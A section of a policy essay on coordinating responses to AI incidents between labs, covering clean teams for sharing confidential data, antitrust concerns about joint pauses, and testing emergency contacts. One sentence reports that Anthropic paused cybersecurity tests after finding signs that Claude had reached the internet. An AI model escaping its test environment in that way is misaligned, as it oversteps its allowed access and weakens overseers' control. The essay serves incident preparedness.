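### Secrets, collusion and practice

A lab that lets a rival's engineers into its systems may expose its trade secrets, so it has good reason to ask for help that doesn't require access. The rival can answer yes or no to each trace on a list, or send a detection tool for the affected company to run itself. If the engineers do need access, the labs could use a practice from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" sees the other side's confidential data and stays away from competing work for an agreed period. A lab with few suitable experts may be unwilling to keep one off competing work for six months, so an independent security firm will often be the better choice.

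Pausing similar work raises a different suspicion, that the labs are colluding. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A joint pause after an incident would make that charge harder to dismiss, and it would also carry a risk under competition law.

The coordinator can avoid most of this problem by telling every lab about the fault and letting each decide alone whether to pause. Anthropic, for example, stopped its cybersecurity tests without an agreement on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. A pause should cover only the work that might have the fault and end once the lab has fixed it. If labs believe a longer joint pause is necessary, they should ask a public authority to approve it openly.

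The most practical objection is that people will not follow a plan they have never tried. Phone numbers go out of date, and the engineer on call may not know that the plan exists. OpenAI's September email to Australia went unread for about 36 hours, which shows how much can depend on having the right contact.

The IAEA regularly tests its emergency arrangements. Some tests simply check that national contacts respond, while others are large exercises held every few years. AI labs and hosts could start with the simple checks. The CERT would call each company's contact at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, read out an invented server name and time how long it took to get an answer.
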